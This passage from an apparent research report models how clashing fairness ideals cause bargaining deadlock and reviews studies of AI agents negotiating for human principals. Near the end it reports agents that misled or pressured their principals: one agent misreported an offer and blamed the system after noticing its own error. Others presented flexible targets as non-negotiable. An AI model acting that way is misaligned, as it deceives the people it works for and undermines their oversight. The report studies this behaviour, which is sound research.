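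The two sets of results do not necessarily conflict. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude from their own and their coauthors' studies that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. Participants in the lawsuit study had 27 pages they could read selectively, while those in the quiz study had only a ranking, and the bias in Vienna was already small before bargaining. The Vienna students also learned who had won before they started bargaining, and Gächter and Riedl suggest that the students may have revised their views of what was fair as a result.

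### Why most pairs compromise

Opening positions exaggerate how far apart people are. In Vienna, winners who made the first offer asked for 71.6 percent on average but thought 66.7 percent was fair. Losers who made the first offer proposed giving the winner 52.4 percent but thought 61.1 percent was fair. About 14 of the 19 percentage points between these opening positions were tactical, so people could concede them without giving up anything they believed was theirs.

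Many people also recognize the other side's claim. Losers in Vienna sent 28 messages about fairness, and in 13 of them they argued that the winner should get more for performing better. When both sides accept that one of them deserves more, they only have to agree on how much.

Winners in Vienna who thought they deserved a larger share still earned more on average, even counting failed negotiations as zero. This fits Birkeland and Tungodden's prediction that a larger claim brings more money as long as a deal remains possible. The higher earnings give people a reason to hold out, and some will hold out too long to reach a deal.

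### What makes failure more likely

The next table compares failure rates in the experiments where claims conflicted. The ranges show roughly which underlying rates are consistent with each result.

| Experiment | Limit on bargaining | Result without a deal | Failures | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gächter and Riedl, main experiment | 15 minutes | Nothing | 7 of 44 | 8–29% |
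| Gächter and Riedl, fairness question before the quiz | 15 minutes | Nothing | 5 of 22 | 10–43% |
| Karagözoğlu and Riedl, told who did better | 10 minutes | Nothing | 3 of 74 | 1–11% |
| Birkeland | 4% lost per refusal | Money keeps shrinking | 0 of 112 | 0–3% |
| Babcock and colleagues, no list | 30 minutes | Judge's award minus fees | 9 of 26 | 19–54% |
| Babcock and colleagues, listed weaknesses | 30 minutes | Judge's award minus fees | 1 of 23 | 1–21% |

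Birkeland's range is too narrow because the same students bargained repeatedly. In Luhan and colleagues' study, bargaining failed at most 3 percent of the time, which is close to the low rate in Maastricht.

A deadline is most dangerous when waiting until then costs nothing. Each side can hold out to see whether the other gives in, and if both misjudge the final seconds, they lose everything. When each refusal costs money, they have a reason to settle earlier and time to correct a mistake. Failures to agree destroyed 16 percent of the money in the Vienna experiment, while delay destroyed 8 percent in Birkeland's. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the cost of waiting may not explain the whole difference.

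Negotiations also fail more often when the consequences of failure are milder. In *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, Kritikos found that about 10 percent failed when failure meant earning nothing. The rate rose to one in three when failure meant that an arbitrator would choose any division he liked. It rose only slightly when the arbitrator had to pick one of the two final offers, which gives each side a reason to make a reasonable offer. In the lawsuit experiments, a judge decided if the two sides didn't agree, so their 35 percent failure rate is probably too high for disputes in which no deal means no money.

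A third party can also make agreement easier. In another part of Birkeland's experiment, 48 students could hand the dispute to an impartial student at any time, at a cost of 5 percent to each side. They did so in only 15 of 96 negotiations. The average number of rounds fell from 3.3 to 1.3 and the average loss from 8 to 3 percent, because people made first offers closer to what each side had produced. Unlike the arbitrators in many earlier experiments, this third party was available from the start, so a bargainer facing an unfair demand could end the dispute early.

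### Small stakes and anonymous partners

The sums in these experiments were small. Pairs divided about €15 in Vienna and $10 in the original lawsuit experiment, so refusing an unfair offer cost little. People might accept less fair offers when thousands of dollars are at stake, and these failure rates would then overstate how often large disputes end without agreement. But large stakes do not guarantee agreement. Karagözoğlu and Riedl describe a labor dispute in the NBA, the American basketball league, that lasted 191 days in the 1998–1999 season. It cost the players about $500 million and the team owners about $1 billion, and one of the main issues was how much each side had contributed to the league's success.

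Anonymity could have raised or lowered the rate of disagreement. Participants did not know their partners and had no reputation or future business with them to protect. Outside the laboratory, a company may settle to keep a good customer, or refuse because a concession would set a precedent. Babcock and colleagues mention precedents and the use of agents as features of real lawsuits that their experiment left out.

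Field evidence suggests that experience does not eliminate the bias. Babcock and Loewenstein review a study of negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The two sides picked different districts as fair comparisons for pay, each suiting its own interests, and the study linked these judgments to impasses. Autor cautions that the negotiators' answers may have been strategic and that some other factor could explain the link.

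People can also be biased when they represent someone else. Stark and Milyavsky report that, in earlier research, lawyers and law students acting for a client were overconfident and judged fairness in self-serving ways.

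## How often two principals' claims would conflict

Each bargaining experiment covered only one kind of dispute, so estimating how often bargaining would fail in other kinds requires a calculation. The estimates below apply Birkeland and Tungodden's bargaining model to findings by Cappelen and colleagues on how common each fairness ideal is and how much weight people put on it. None of these researchers did this calculation.

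If random people took Anna's and Ben's places, about 32 percent of pairs would make incompatible claims and about 6 percent would have no possible deal. If everyone adopted the fairness ideal that favored them, all pairs would make incompatible claims and about 32 percent would have no possible deal. The two 32 percent figures match by coincidence. The same figures would apply to AI delegates that copied their principals' claims and weights exactly.

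### The chance of incompatible claims

If a fraction p of people hold each ideal, two random people share an ideal with probability Σp², the sum of the squared fractions. They hold different ideals with probability 1 − Σp². Only half of these pairs make incompatible claims, because each combination of ideals is equally likely to occur either way round, and in one of the two cases each party asks for less than the other would grant. So

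probability of incompatible claims = (1 − Σp²) / 2

The shares of Norwegian students holding each ideal were 43.5, 38.1 and 18.4 percent, so Σp² is 0.368. About 63 percent of random pairs would therefore hold different ideals, and 31.6 percent would make incompatible claims.

This result is not very sensitive to the exact fractions. With three ideals, the formula's maximum is one-third, reached when the ideals are equally common. Across the approximate 95 percent ranges for the three estimates, the formula gives 25 to 33 percent.

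As the number of fairness ideals grows, the probability that two principals' claims conflict rises toward one-half. Hufe and Weishaar found that most people hold intermediate positions, so two people will often differ only a little. Nearly half of all pairs might then make incompatible claims, but many of these pairs would together claim only a few dollars more than there is to divide. The size of this excess matters more for deadlock than how often claims conflict.

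The formula also assumes that every ideal gives a different answer in the case at hand. Where two ideals agree, they count as one. Anna and Ben's case separates all three, but many disputes do not. In the Norwegian experiment, the probability depended on how the two partners differed:

| Difference between the partners | Decisions | Probability of incompatible claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 0% |
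| Investment only | 50 | 25% |
| Return only | 54 | 15% |
| Both | 42 | 24% or 32% |

In the last row, the lower figure applies when the larger investment and the higher return cancel out. The average over all 190 decisions is about 17 percent, slightly more than half the figure for Anna and Ben.

### Converting the weight on fairness

Whether incompatible claims rule out a deal depends on β, the weight on fairness. Cappelen and colleagues estimated this weight on a different scale. In their model, a person who keeps the amount y out of a total X, and whose ideal awards them m, has utility

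γy − b(y − m)² / (2X)

where γ is the weight on money and b the weight on fairness. Dividing by γX turns the amounts into shares, x = y/X and s = m/X, and gives

x − (b / 2γ)(x − s)²

This is Birkeland and Tungodden's utility function with β = b / (2γ).

The estimate of γ is 28.359. The logarithm of b follows a normal distribution with a mean of 5.385 and a standard deviation of 3.371, so the median of b is e^5.385, or about 218. The median β is therefore 218 / (2 × 28.359), or 3.85.

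Birkeland and Tungodden give 7.7, exactly twice as much. Dividing 218 by 28.359 gives 7.7, so they probably overlooked the 2 in the denominator of the original formula. Two results in the earlier paper support the lower figure. Cappelen and colleagues calculate that someone with the median weight who considers an equal split fair would offer 350 kroner out of 1,000. At β = 3.85, the best offer is 370, which rounds to 350 if offers are in multiples of 50. At 7.7, it is 435, which rounds to 450. Cappelen and colleagues also find that about 35 percent of people care so little about fairness that they would do best to keep everything. In Birkeland and Tungodden's model, this happens when β is below 1, which is true of 34 percent of people under the lower conversion and 27 percent under the higher one.

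The figure of 7.7 is twice the median β of 3.85, not an average. The mean is more than 1,100 because a few people have enormous estimated weights. The spread of β across people matters more than the choice between 3.85 and 7.7. A quarter of people have a β below 0.4 and another quarter have one above 37. With a claim of $750, Ben would accept $146 if his β were 0.4, but would refuse anything below about $620 if it were 37.

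A prediction based on a single typical weight is therefore misleading, because it implies that either every pair with claims of $800 and $750 could reach a deal or none could.

### Pairs with no possible deal

To use the whole distribution, give Anna and Ben each a random β, independent of the other's and of their ideals. Then work out the lowest share each would accept, and count how often the two shares add up to more than the whole. Numerical integration gives these results:

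| Anna's ideal | Ben's ideal | Percentage of random pairs | No possible deal, among these pairs | No possible deal, as a percentage of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian | 7.0% | 32% | 2.2% |
| Liberal egalitarian | Strict egalitarian | 16.6% | 16% | 2.7% |
| Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | 8.0% | 13% | 1.0% |
| All incompatible claims | | 31.6% | 19% | 5.9% |

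Four out of five pairs with incompatible claims could still make a deal, mainly because one indifferent party is enough. Even when Anna claims $800 and Ben claims $750, in 53 percent of pairs at least one of them has a weight low enough to accept the other's idea of a fair division. A deal is impossible in about two-thirds of the remaining 47 percent.

With a median of 7.7 instead of 3.85, the share of all pairs with no possible deal rises from 5.9 to 8.4 percent.

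Anna and Ben's case is also extreme because Ben's price is twelve times Anna's. In the Norwegian experiment, one partner's return was at most twice the other's. When partners there held conflicting ideals, their claims together typically exceeded the total by a sixth. Only about 7 percent of pairs with such claims would have no possible deal. Across the experiment's whole mix of cases, about 1 percent of random pairs would have no possible deal.

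### If people adopt the ideal that favors them

These figures assume that a person's ideal is unrelated to their position. Several findings in Almås and colleagues' review of research on attitudes to inequality suggest that the two are related. Norwegian 15-year-olds from families with low income and little education were more often egalitarian than others their age. In an experiment by Cassar and Klein, people who had lost a tournament later gave more to the losers of similar contests. Both groups are also more likely to be on the side that equality favors.

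In the extreme case, everyone adopts whichever of the three ideals pays them most. Anna is always a liberal egalitarian who claims $800, and Ben is always a libertarian who claims $750, so their claims always conflict. The first row of the previous table then applies to every pair, and about 32 percent of pairs have no possible deal. With a median weight of 7.7, the figure would be 42 percent.

People probably fall somewhere between these extremes. In Bochum, about half of the first offers followed the ideal most favorable to the person making them when it differed from the one that person had stated. The next table is based on the assumption that some people always adopt the ideal most favorable to them, while everyone else's ideals follow the Norwegian estimates regardless of position.

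| People who always adopt the most favorable ideal | Incompatible claims | No possible deal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 6% |
| A quarter | 51% | 11% |
| Half | 69% | 17% |
| All | 100% | 32% |

If each principal held whichever fairness ideal favored them most, their claims would conflict in 77 percent of pairs in the Norwegian experiment's mix of cases. The only exceptions would be pairs whose two members had the same investments and returns. But only about 6 percent of all pairs would have no possible deal.

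The higher figures apply only if people sincerely believe in the ideals of fairness that benefit them. Evidence on whether they do is mixed, so 32 percent is best read as an upper estimate for this case, given these weights.

### Other countries

The spectator experiment by Almås and colleagues gives the share of each type in the general populations of the United States and Norway. The next table uses these shares, counting meritocrats as liberal egalitarians and leaving out people who fitted none of the three types. It keeps the weights of the Norwegian students.

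| Anna | Ben | Incompatible claims | No possible deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | 31% | 7% |
| Norwegian | Norwegian | 31% | 6% |
| American | Norwegian | 27% | 5% |
| Norwegian | American | 39% | 8% |

Conflict is about equally likely for same-country pairs whichever country they come from. In mixed pairs, it is more likely when Ben, who had the lucky price, is the American, as it was for windfalls.

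Studies vary a lot in their estimates of the share of Americans who are libertarians, but this matters less here than it did for windfalls. Across the four general American samples described earlier, 25 to 31 percent of pairs have incompatible claims, and 5 to 8 percent have no possible deal.

Few people in China, India and many low- and middle-income countries are meritocrats, according to Almås and colleagues. In a country with no meritocrats, split evenly between strict egalitarians and libertarians, 25 percent of pairs would make incompatible claims in Anna and Ben's case, and about 3 percent would have no possible deal. The most severe conflict could not occur, because nobody would support Anna's claim to $800. The egalitarian and libertarian ideals would be further apart in a dispute where luck and effort favored the same person.

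How much people in a country value fairness could matter more than the mix of fairness ideals they hold, but Almås and colleagues know of no study that compares how people in different countries trade fairness against their own income. Their experiment with American and Norwegian spectators estimates how much the spectators value fairness relative to the total payout, not relative to their own money.

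### How far the estimates could move

The sample of 96 students leaves the weights uncertain. The mean of log β has a standard error of 0.349, so a range of two standard errors either way puts the median β between 1.9 and 7.7. Across that range, the probability that random pairs have no possible deal runs from 4 to 8 percent, and the self-serving figure from 22 to 42 percent. Birkeland and Tungodden's 7.7 probably results from a slip, but it is at the upper end of the range for the median β.

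The upper part of the distribution is a bigger problem because the students' proposals were too coarse to distinguish between high weights. Every student proposed a multiple of 50 kroner, and 184 of the 190 proposals were multiples of 100. When dividing 1,000 kroner in steps of 50, anyone with a β above 20 would do best to choose exactly the fair amount. A student with a β of 30 and one with a β of 90 would therefore usually make the same proposal, although their weights lead to different results in bargaining. About 31 percent of the estimated weights are above 20, and their exact values depend heavily on the assumption that the logarithm of β is normally distributed.

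Capping every weight at 20 lowers the 6 percent figure for random pairs to 2 percent, because the two milder conflicts rule out a deal only at higher weights. A cap of 100 lowers it only to 5.4 percent, so most of the estimate depends on weights between 20 and 100, a range where giving money away reveals little about a person. The self-serving figure is less sensitive, falling from 32 to 27 percent with a cap of 20.

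Intermediate views would also lower the estimated share of pairs with no possible deal. Suppose each person's view lies halfway between their assigned ideal and an equal split, so that a liberal egalitarian Anna claims $650 and a libertarian Ben claims $625. The same 32 percent of random pairs still make incompatible claims, but only 2.3 percent have no possible deal. If everyone adopts the favorable view, the share with no possible deal is 14 percent instead of 32 percent.

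All the figures also depend on the assumption that leaving with nothing does not feel unfair. If having no deal carried even the small penalty considered earlier, almost every pair would have a possible deal.

### Comparison with human bargaining

If the model and the weights are right, observed failure rates should be at least as high as the calculated rates, because some pairs fail to agree even when a deal is possible.

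| Experiment | Assumed claims | Calculated rate of no possible deal | Observed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht, told who did better | Exceed the whole by about 8% | 2% | 4% |
| Bochum | Typical first demands when one party produced two-thirds | 2% | At most 3% |
| Vienna, main experiment | Average stated views in failed pairs | Under 1% | 16% |
| Vienna, main experiment | Original claims of 1,660 and 830 points | 10% | 16% |

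The first two results are close to the calculated rates, though only three pairs failed in Maastricht and at most five in Bochum. The results are also consistent with every failure having been tactical.

The Vienna results are harder to interpret, because the students' stated views were too close together to explain the failures. If the students had all insisted on the original claims, four or five of the 44 pairs would have had no possible deal under the model, whereas seven pairs actually failed. The threshold for those claims, a common weight of 42, is far above the averages that Birkeland and Tungodden cite, but about a quarter of the estimated weights are at least that high. Sincere conviction could therefore explain some of the failures if the students were more attached to their original claims than their answers about fairness suggest.

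Birkeland and Tungodden report no failures in 112 negotiations between Norwegian students whose pay per word differed by up to a factor of two. If half of the pairs had different pay rates but similar output, the calculation would predict about one failure with ideals that matched the students' later answers, and about four with fully self-serving ideals. Observing no failures would not be surprising in the first case but would be unlikely in the second, although the negotiations were not independent.

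None of these experiments tests the 32 percent figure for pairs with no possible deal, because the claims in all of them were much closer together than Anna's $800 and Ben's $750. The model gives plausible results for small conflicts, but its prediction for large ones is an extrapolation.

### What the estimates assume

The model assumes that the weight β, estimated from people who could take as much as they liked, also predicts when people will refuse a share they consider too small. In Nunnari and Pozzi's estimates, the average penalty for having less than another person was about 40 percent larger than the penalty for having more. If β were 40 percent larger for shares below a person's claim, the estimates would rise to about 7 percent for random pairs and 37 percent for self-serving ones. But someone who gives generously when in control may also be unusually willing to compromise, which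 the model doesn't account for.

The calculation keeps each party's weight on fairness, β, fixed, as if the party faced a single decision to accept or refuse. Birkeland and Tungodden suggest that concern for fairness may weaken in later rounds, which would explain why long negotiations in their experiment typically ended in equal splits. Bargaining over several rounds could therefore produce deals that the calculation treats as impossible, but it could also make people angrier and less willing to concede.

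In Anna and Ben's case, both sides know how much of each person's income came from luck. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden find that when people don't know this, meritocrats who ignore evidence about the case at hand often act like egalitarians, while those who ignore how common luck is in general often act like libertarians. If half of the liberal egalitarians among the Norwegian students acted like egalitarians and the other half like libertarians, incompatible claims in Anna and Ben's case would fall from 32 to 23 percent, because nobody would claim $800. But people may also interpret unclear facts in their own favor, which would make conflict more common. Almås and colleagues report evidence consistent with such a bias in beliefs about inequality.

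**Random matching.** People who negotiate often come from the same country, profession or company, and may agree about fairness more often than strangers do. In Anna and Ben's case, if 80 percent of people in a group held one ideal and 10 percent held each of the other two, only 17 percent of random pairs would make incompatible claims. Other relationships pair people with opposing views, such as an employer who tolerates inequality and a worker who does not.

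**Weights unrelated to ideals.** Cappelen and colleagues estimated one distribution of weights for all three ideals, which assumes that how much people care about fairness is unrelated to which ideal they hold. If libertarians cared less about fairness than other people, a libertarian Ben would be easier to satisfy and deadlock would be rarer. Evidence from Norwegian teenagers gives some support to the assumption. Family background was related to their ideals, but it made no difference to how much they gave away when two teenagers had each earned 50 kroner and one decided how to divide the 100.

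## What AI delegates take over from their principals and how they bargain

The estimates for AI delegates assume that each one exactly copies its principal's claim and the weight its principal puts on fairness. A real delegate has to infer both from limited evidence, and its underlying language model has its own bargaining tendencies. In recent experiments, people's wording, asking prices and personality traits affected how their agents bargained. None of them tested whether an agent had learned its principal's view of fairness.

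### What a single choice reveals

Suppose again that Anna can divide the $1,000 as she likes and keeps $900. With the utility function from Birkeland and Tungodden's model, someone whose partner cannot refuse does best to keep the share

x = s + 1 / (2β)

or the whole sum if this comes to more than 1. All three ideals fit this choice, but they imply very different behavior once Ben can refuse.

| Anna's ideal | Her claim | β that explains keeping $900 | Lowest amount she would accept in bargaining |
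|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal egalitarian | $800 | 5.0 | $488 |
| Strict egalitarian | $500 | 1.25 | $152 |
| Libertarian | $250 | 0.77 | $35 |

A delegate that took Anna for a strict egalitarian would accept $200 for her, even if she were really a liberal egalitarian and would prefer no deal. The opposite mistake would lead the delegate to refuse $400 that she would have accepted.

A value-learning system could estimate how likely each of the three explanations is by starting with the Norwegian estimates of how common each ideal and weight is, then working out how often each ideal would lead someone to keep about $900. If it counts any amount from $875 to $925 and ignores mistakes, the probability is 75 percent that Anna is a liberal egalitarian, 20 percent that she is a strict egalitarian and 5 percent that she is a libertarian. A liberal egalitarian keeps about $900 at any β between 4 and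 6.7, while a strict egalitarian does so only between 1.18 and 1.33, and fewer people have a weight in that narrow range.

If Anna kept everything, the system's estimate of her ideal would change very little. The probability that she is a liberal egalitarian would rise from 38 to 46 percent, while the probability that she is a strict egalitarian would fall from 44 to 40 percent and that she is a libertarian from 18 to 15 percent. People who care little about fairness take everything regardless of their ideal, which helps explain why Cappelen and colleagues could not usefully classify individual students.

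### What more evidence adds

A second choice can separate the weight from the ideal if all the ideals agree on what is fair in that case. If Anna and Ben had each made 50 units that sold for $10, every ideal would award her $500, and whatever she kept above that would depend only on her weight. She would keep $600 if she were the liberal egalitarian in the table, $900 if she were the strict egalitarian and everything if she were the libertarian. The system could work out her weight from this choice, then infer her ideal from her original choice of $900.

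Two choices are enough only if Anna is consistent and precise. Many of the Oxford students in Ubeda's experiment switched to whichever rule paid them best, and a system can detect this only by observing someone both when luck helps them and when it hurts them. Rounding can also make different values of β look the same. As a liberal egalitarian, Anna would keep $825 if her β were 20 and $802.50 if it were 200, and she might round both to $800. But the lowest amount she would accept in bargaining would be $623 in the first case and $739 in the second.

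The system could instead ask Anna for the least she would accept. Her answer would be enough for the current dispute but may not help with the next one. If she says $450, she could be a liberal egalitarian with a β of 3.7 or a strict egalitarian with a β of 180. If she later changes places with Ben, so that she makes 25 units that sell for $30 each, she would accept as little as $66 as a liberal egalitarian but still insist on $450 as a strict egalitarian.

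Anna's answers to questions about strangers would reveal her ideal of fairness more directly, but they wouldn't show how much money she would give up to get a fair share herself. A system therefore also needs evidence from situations where her own money is at stake.

An interview can add reasons and facts that choices leave out. Anna can explain why she thinks Ben's price was luck, which helps a delegate apply her view to a new product. She can also correct a misunderstanding. But what people say is weak evidence of how they will bargain, as the Bochum experiment showed.

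A principal's judgments may conflict with their bargaining behavior. Ben, for example, may apply liberal egalitarian standards when he judges strangers but libertarian ones when he bargains. More data can help predict what he would demand, but it will not show which standards his delegate should follow, so Ben or the designer has to choose.

### What written instructions carry over

People pass on more than they intend when they write instructions for an agent. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked each participant to write a "strategic playbook" for an AI agent that would buy a used car for them, and another for an agent that would sell one. The agents then negotiated with other participants' agents over several rounds.

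The car was a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade it in elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in between made both better off than no deal. Participants earned a bonus that rose with the average share of the $4,000 difference that their agents won as buyer and seller. Before submitting their instructions, participants saw examples of good and bad ones and could run as many practice negotiations as they wanted.

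Although everyone had the same goal, the agents' results varied at least as much as when people negotiated the same sale themselves. When the researchers matched agents with different counterparts, the results depended systematically on who had written the instructions. Participants' characteristics, including gender and personality, explained about 17 percent of the variation, although the agents received no information about them. A numerical representation of the instructions' text explained 63 percent. Some relationships between personal traits and results were the reverse of those in the human negotiations.

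Imas and colleagues compare the instructions people give their agents to an incomplete contract, because nobody can write down what an agent should do in every situation. The agent has to fill the gaps, and the wording of the instructions influences how. People also differed in their ability to get an AI agent to pursue their goals effectively, which the researchers call machine fluency. The pattern changed little with more capable models.

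The design leaves open whether agents take on their principals' views of fairness, because participants earned more only by winning more of the surplus. But the study shows that two principals who want the same thing can have agents that bargain differently. If Anna and another liberal egalitarian each described their view to a delegate, one delegate could concede sooner because of how the view was worded. An observer might then mistake a difference in writing skill for a difference in how much the two principals care about fairness.

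### Asking for a negotiating style

In their Project Deal interviews, some participants told Claude to bargain hard, and others wanted it to be friendly. One asked it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another did not want colleagues to think of him as a haggler. Anthropic had Claude classify the interviews and compared the results.

| | Estimated effect of asking for an aggressive style | Approximate 95 percent range |
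|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sold | 5 points higher | 8 points lower to 18 points higher |
| Price received by sellers, allowing for asking prices | $0.95 higher | $0.76 lower to $2.66 higher |
| Price paid by buyers | $0.56 higher | $3.33 lower to $4.45 higher |

None of these effects was statistically significant. Before the adjustment for asking prices, aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from their asking prices, which were about $26 higher on average. This suggests that a concrete number in the instructions affected the results more than a general request for toughness. If the same is true of fairness, a delegate told to claim $800 might follow its principal's view more closely than one told that fairness matters a great deal.

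The agents did follow instructions about style. One participant asked their agent to act as an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it stayed in character throughout its listings and negotiations. A different style did not necessarily lead to different prices.

The choice of model had a clearer effect. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, two with only Claude Opus 4.5 and two with a random mix of Opus 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

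Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than instructions. The ranges in the table are too wide to establish this, since they include style effects about as large as the model effects. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, so they might have wanted to avoid seeming greedy whatever style they requested.

Participants barely noticed when they had the weaker model, Haiku, instead of Opus. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them, and 11 preferred what Haiku had. A principal might also fail to notice that a delegate had misunderstood their view of fairness, because they would see the final deal but not the deals the delegate had turned down.

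### When the principal stays involved

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu et al., 2026) studied agents that can consult their principals during a negotiation. Its 11,200 runs covered seven games and eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.6 Plus, Qwen3.7 Plus and Qwen3.8 Flash. In each run, the same model bargained for both sides, and a separate copy of GPT-5.6 Terra played the principal.

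In half of the runs, neither principal was present, and the agents received written descriptions of what their principals wanted. Only these agents were full delegates. In the other half of the runs, one side's agent could ask its principal for guidance and needed the principal's approval to close a deal. The researchers also ran versions in which the principal either gave guidance only at the start or supplied the facts and then answered every question with "I'll leave it to you."

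| Principal's involvement | Change in payout | Agent misled or pressured its principal | Agent behaved improperly toward the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives guidance throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |
| Gives guidance only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Supplies the facts, then stays passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Absent | (baseline) | Not applicable | 2.6% |

The payout gain came from the principal's guidance, since having a passive principal did not raise payouts. Style requests had only a weak effect in Project Deal, possibly because they were less specific than the simulated principals' advice. In one game, the simulated principal told its agent exactly which items to ask for first and which to give up.

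The benefit was largest in a simple sale, at 35.8 percent, and in an ultimatum game over $100 with repeated offers, at 25.9 percent. It was close to zero in two games where players divide several kinds of items that they value differently, because players can do well there by finding good trades, so a tougher position helps less. Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7 percent on average, which could be due to chance, while Haiku 4.5 gained 19 percent.

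Agents with an involved principal bargained harder. Their opening offers were more extreme on average, they conceded in smaller steps in six of the seven games, and they made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9. The opening offer was clearly related to the payout, with a typical correlation of 0.39, while the size of the concessions mattered less.

The agents also misrepresented what their principals wanted by presenting flexible wishes as fixed limits, which is called preference hardening. In one run, a principal told its agent that the target was flexible and warned against treating it as a minimum, but the agent told the other side that the target was "non-negotiable." Preference hardening occurred in 2.9 percent of runs without a principal and 17.4 percent of runs with one.

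In the bargaining model, preference hardening makes a low β look like a very high one. If Anna would like $800 but would settle for $450, a delegate that calls $800 her minimum hides a large range of acceptable deals. It may intend to concede later, as human negotiators do, but the other side cannot know that. The tactic hardly helped, as its typical correlation with payout was only 0.08.

For full delegates, the relevant rate is closer to 2.9 percent than to 17.4 percent, because nobody consulted the agents in the 2.9 percent condition or approved their deals. Part of the increase may also have come from agents having more wishes to harden. In the simple sale, for example, the written description gave a seller's agent only the production cost and the goal of earning more, so a principal who suggested a target price gave the agent something new to present as a limit. Pan and colleagues used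 GPT-5.6 Sol to identify preference hardening. Its judgments closely matched one researcher's labels, but the comparison covered only 20 negotiations.

The study does not report how often negotiations ended without a deal. A failed negotiation paid nothing in six of the games, so the higher average payouts mean that the guided side lost less from any extra failures than it gained from better terms, but failures could still have been common. The least predictable results came from a contract game with little room for agreement, in which an engineer asking for $120 an hour would accept $100 and a manager with a budget of $90 could go up to $105. A principal's guidance raised the payout by 37.9 percent for Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by 22.9 percent for Sonnet 5. Failed talks could explain some of this difference, but average payouts cannot confirm it.

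Requiring approval also gave agents an opportunity to mislead their principals. In one run, an agent reported that its principal would receive two hats and a ball, although the offer included only the hats. It noticed the mistake in its private reasoning but then told the principal that the system was asking it to confirm a different allocation. In a test with four of the models, removing the approval step cut the rate of misleading behavior toward principals from 13.4 to 4.3 percent and hardly changed the payout gain. About half of Haiku 4.5's runs included at least one case, compared with fewer than 2 percent of GPT-5.6 Terra's.

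### Conceding and agreeing

Without guidance to bargain hard, language models have tended to concede and agree readily. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models from May 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 216 people in the United States. Groups of three traded colored chips. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for each of the other colors. Each player proposed three trades, which the other two could accept or reject.

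People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. The models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five times as many, and they proposed trades that would lose them money more often than people did. Other copies of the same model usually accepted their offers. In the version with three colors, GPT-4o players together achieved 62 percent of the largest possible gain and people achieved 59 percent, so the totals alone would not have shown how differently they bargained. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 percent.

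By accepting offers early, GPT-4o often gave up chips that it later needed for a better trade. A program that the researchers wrote for the game made more demanding offers and faced frequent rejections, but still achieved up to 80 percent of the possible gain. Qian and colleagues suggest that the models may be generous because they were trained for cooperative conversation, though the experiment could not test this. The models played only against copies of themselves, and newer models may behave differently. Pan and colleagues' agents, for example, held out longer when a principal gave them guidance.

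More recent models also reach agreement easily. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgenticPay, a set of 160 negotiations over online purchases, food deliveries, taxi rides and apartments. The agents saw pictures and descriptions of the products and bargained over price and other terms, such as delivery times or the length of a lease. To reach agreement, they had to propose identical contracts within 20 rounds.

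| Model | Negotiations that ran out of time | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 5.7% | 3.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 3.2 |

These rates are similar to those in the human experiments with the fewest failures. But a negotiation could also fail before time ran out, because a contract was invalid if it left either side worse off than no deal. The tasks also differed from disputes over jointly earned money, because the agents had private limits and preferences but no history of work that could make one division seem more deserved than another.

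On average, the agreements left between 33 and 43 percent of the available joint gain unclaimed, because agents failed to trade terms that mattered little to them for terms that mattered more. For every model, fewer than one deal in ten was both close to the best possible total and reasonably balanced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to that total most often, in 21 percent of its agreements, but the gains in these deals often went mainly to one side.

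In a small additional test, Liu and colleagues had a scripted buyer offer the full asking price but add extreme conditions, such as a right to a refund for 100 years. Sellers run by GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL consistently refused. The researchers did not test whether a seller would refuse an acceptable price because it seemed unfair.

### Splitting equally

When agents settle quickly, an equal division is an easy choice. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in a game where two agents buy materials from a shared supply. Each agent had private projects that needed different materials and earned different rewards. The agents could exchange up to five messages each before deciding separately what to buy. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any material, both earned nothing that round. The agents played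 720 games of four rounds each.

The two agents ordered equal amounts of a shared material in 12.5 percent of rounds. In almost half of those rounds, a different division would have earned more in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split equally most often, in 15.9 percent of its rounds, and GPT-5 mini least often, in 10.7 percent. Yao and colleagues see these splits as a shortcut that lets the agents avoid finding out what each needs.

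The equal splits do not seem to reflect a firm commitment to equality. When the researchers gave one pair of models full descriptions of both agents' projects, the share of rounds with a wasteful equal split fell from 5.0 to 1.7 percent. A strict egalitarian with a high β would have kept insisting on equal rewards even when another division produced more. The agents were also splitting materials equally, which can lead to unequal rewards.

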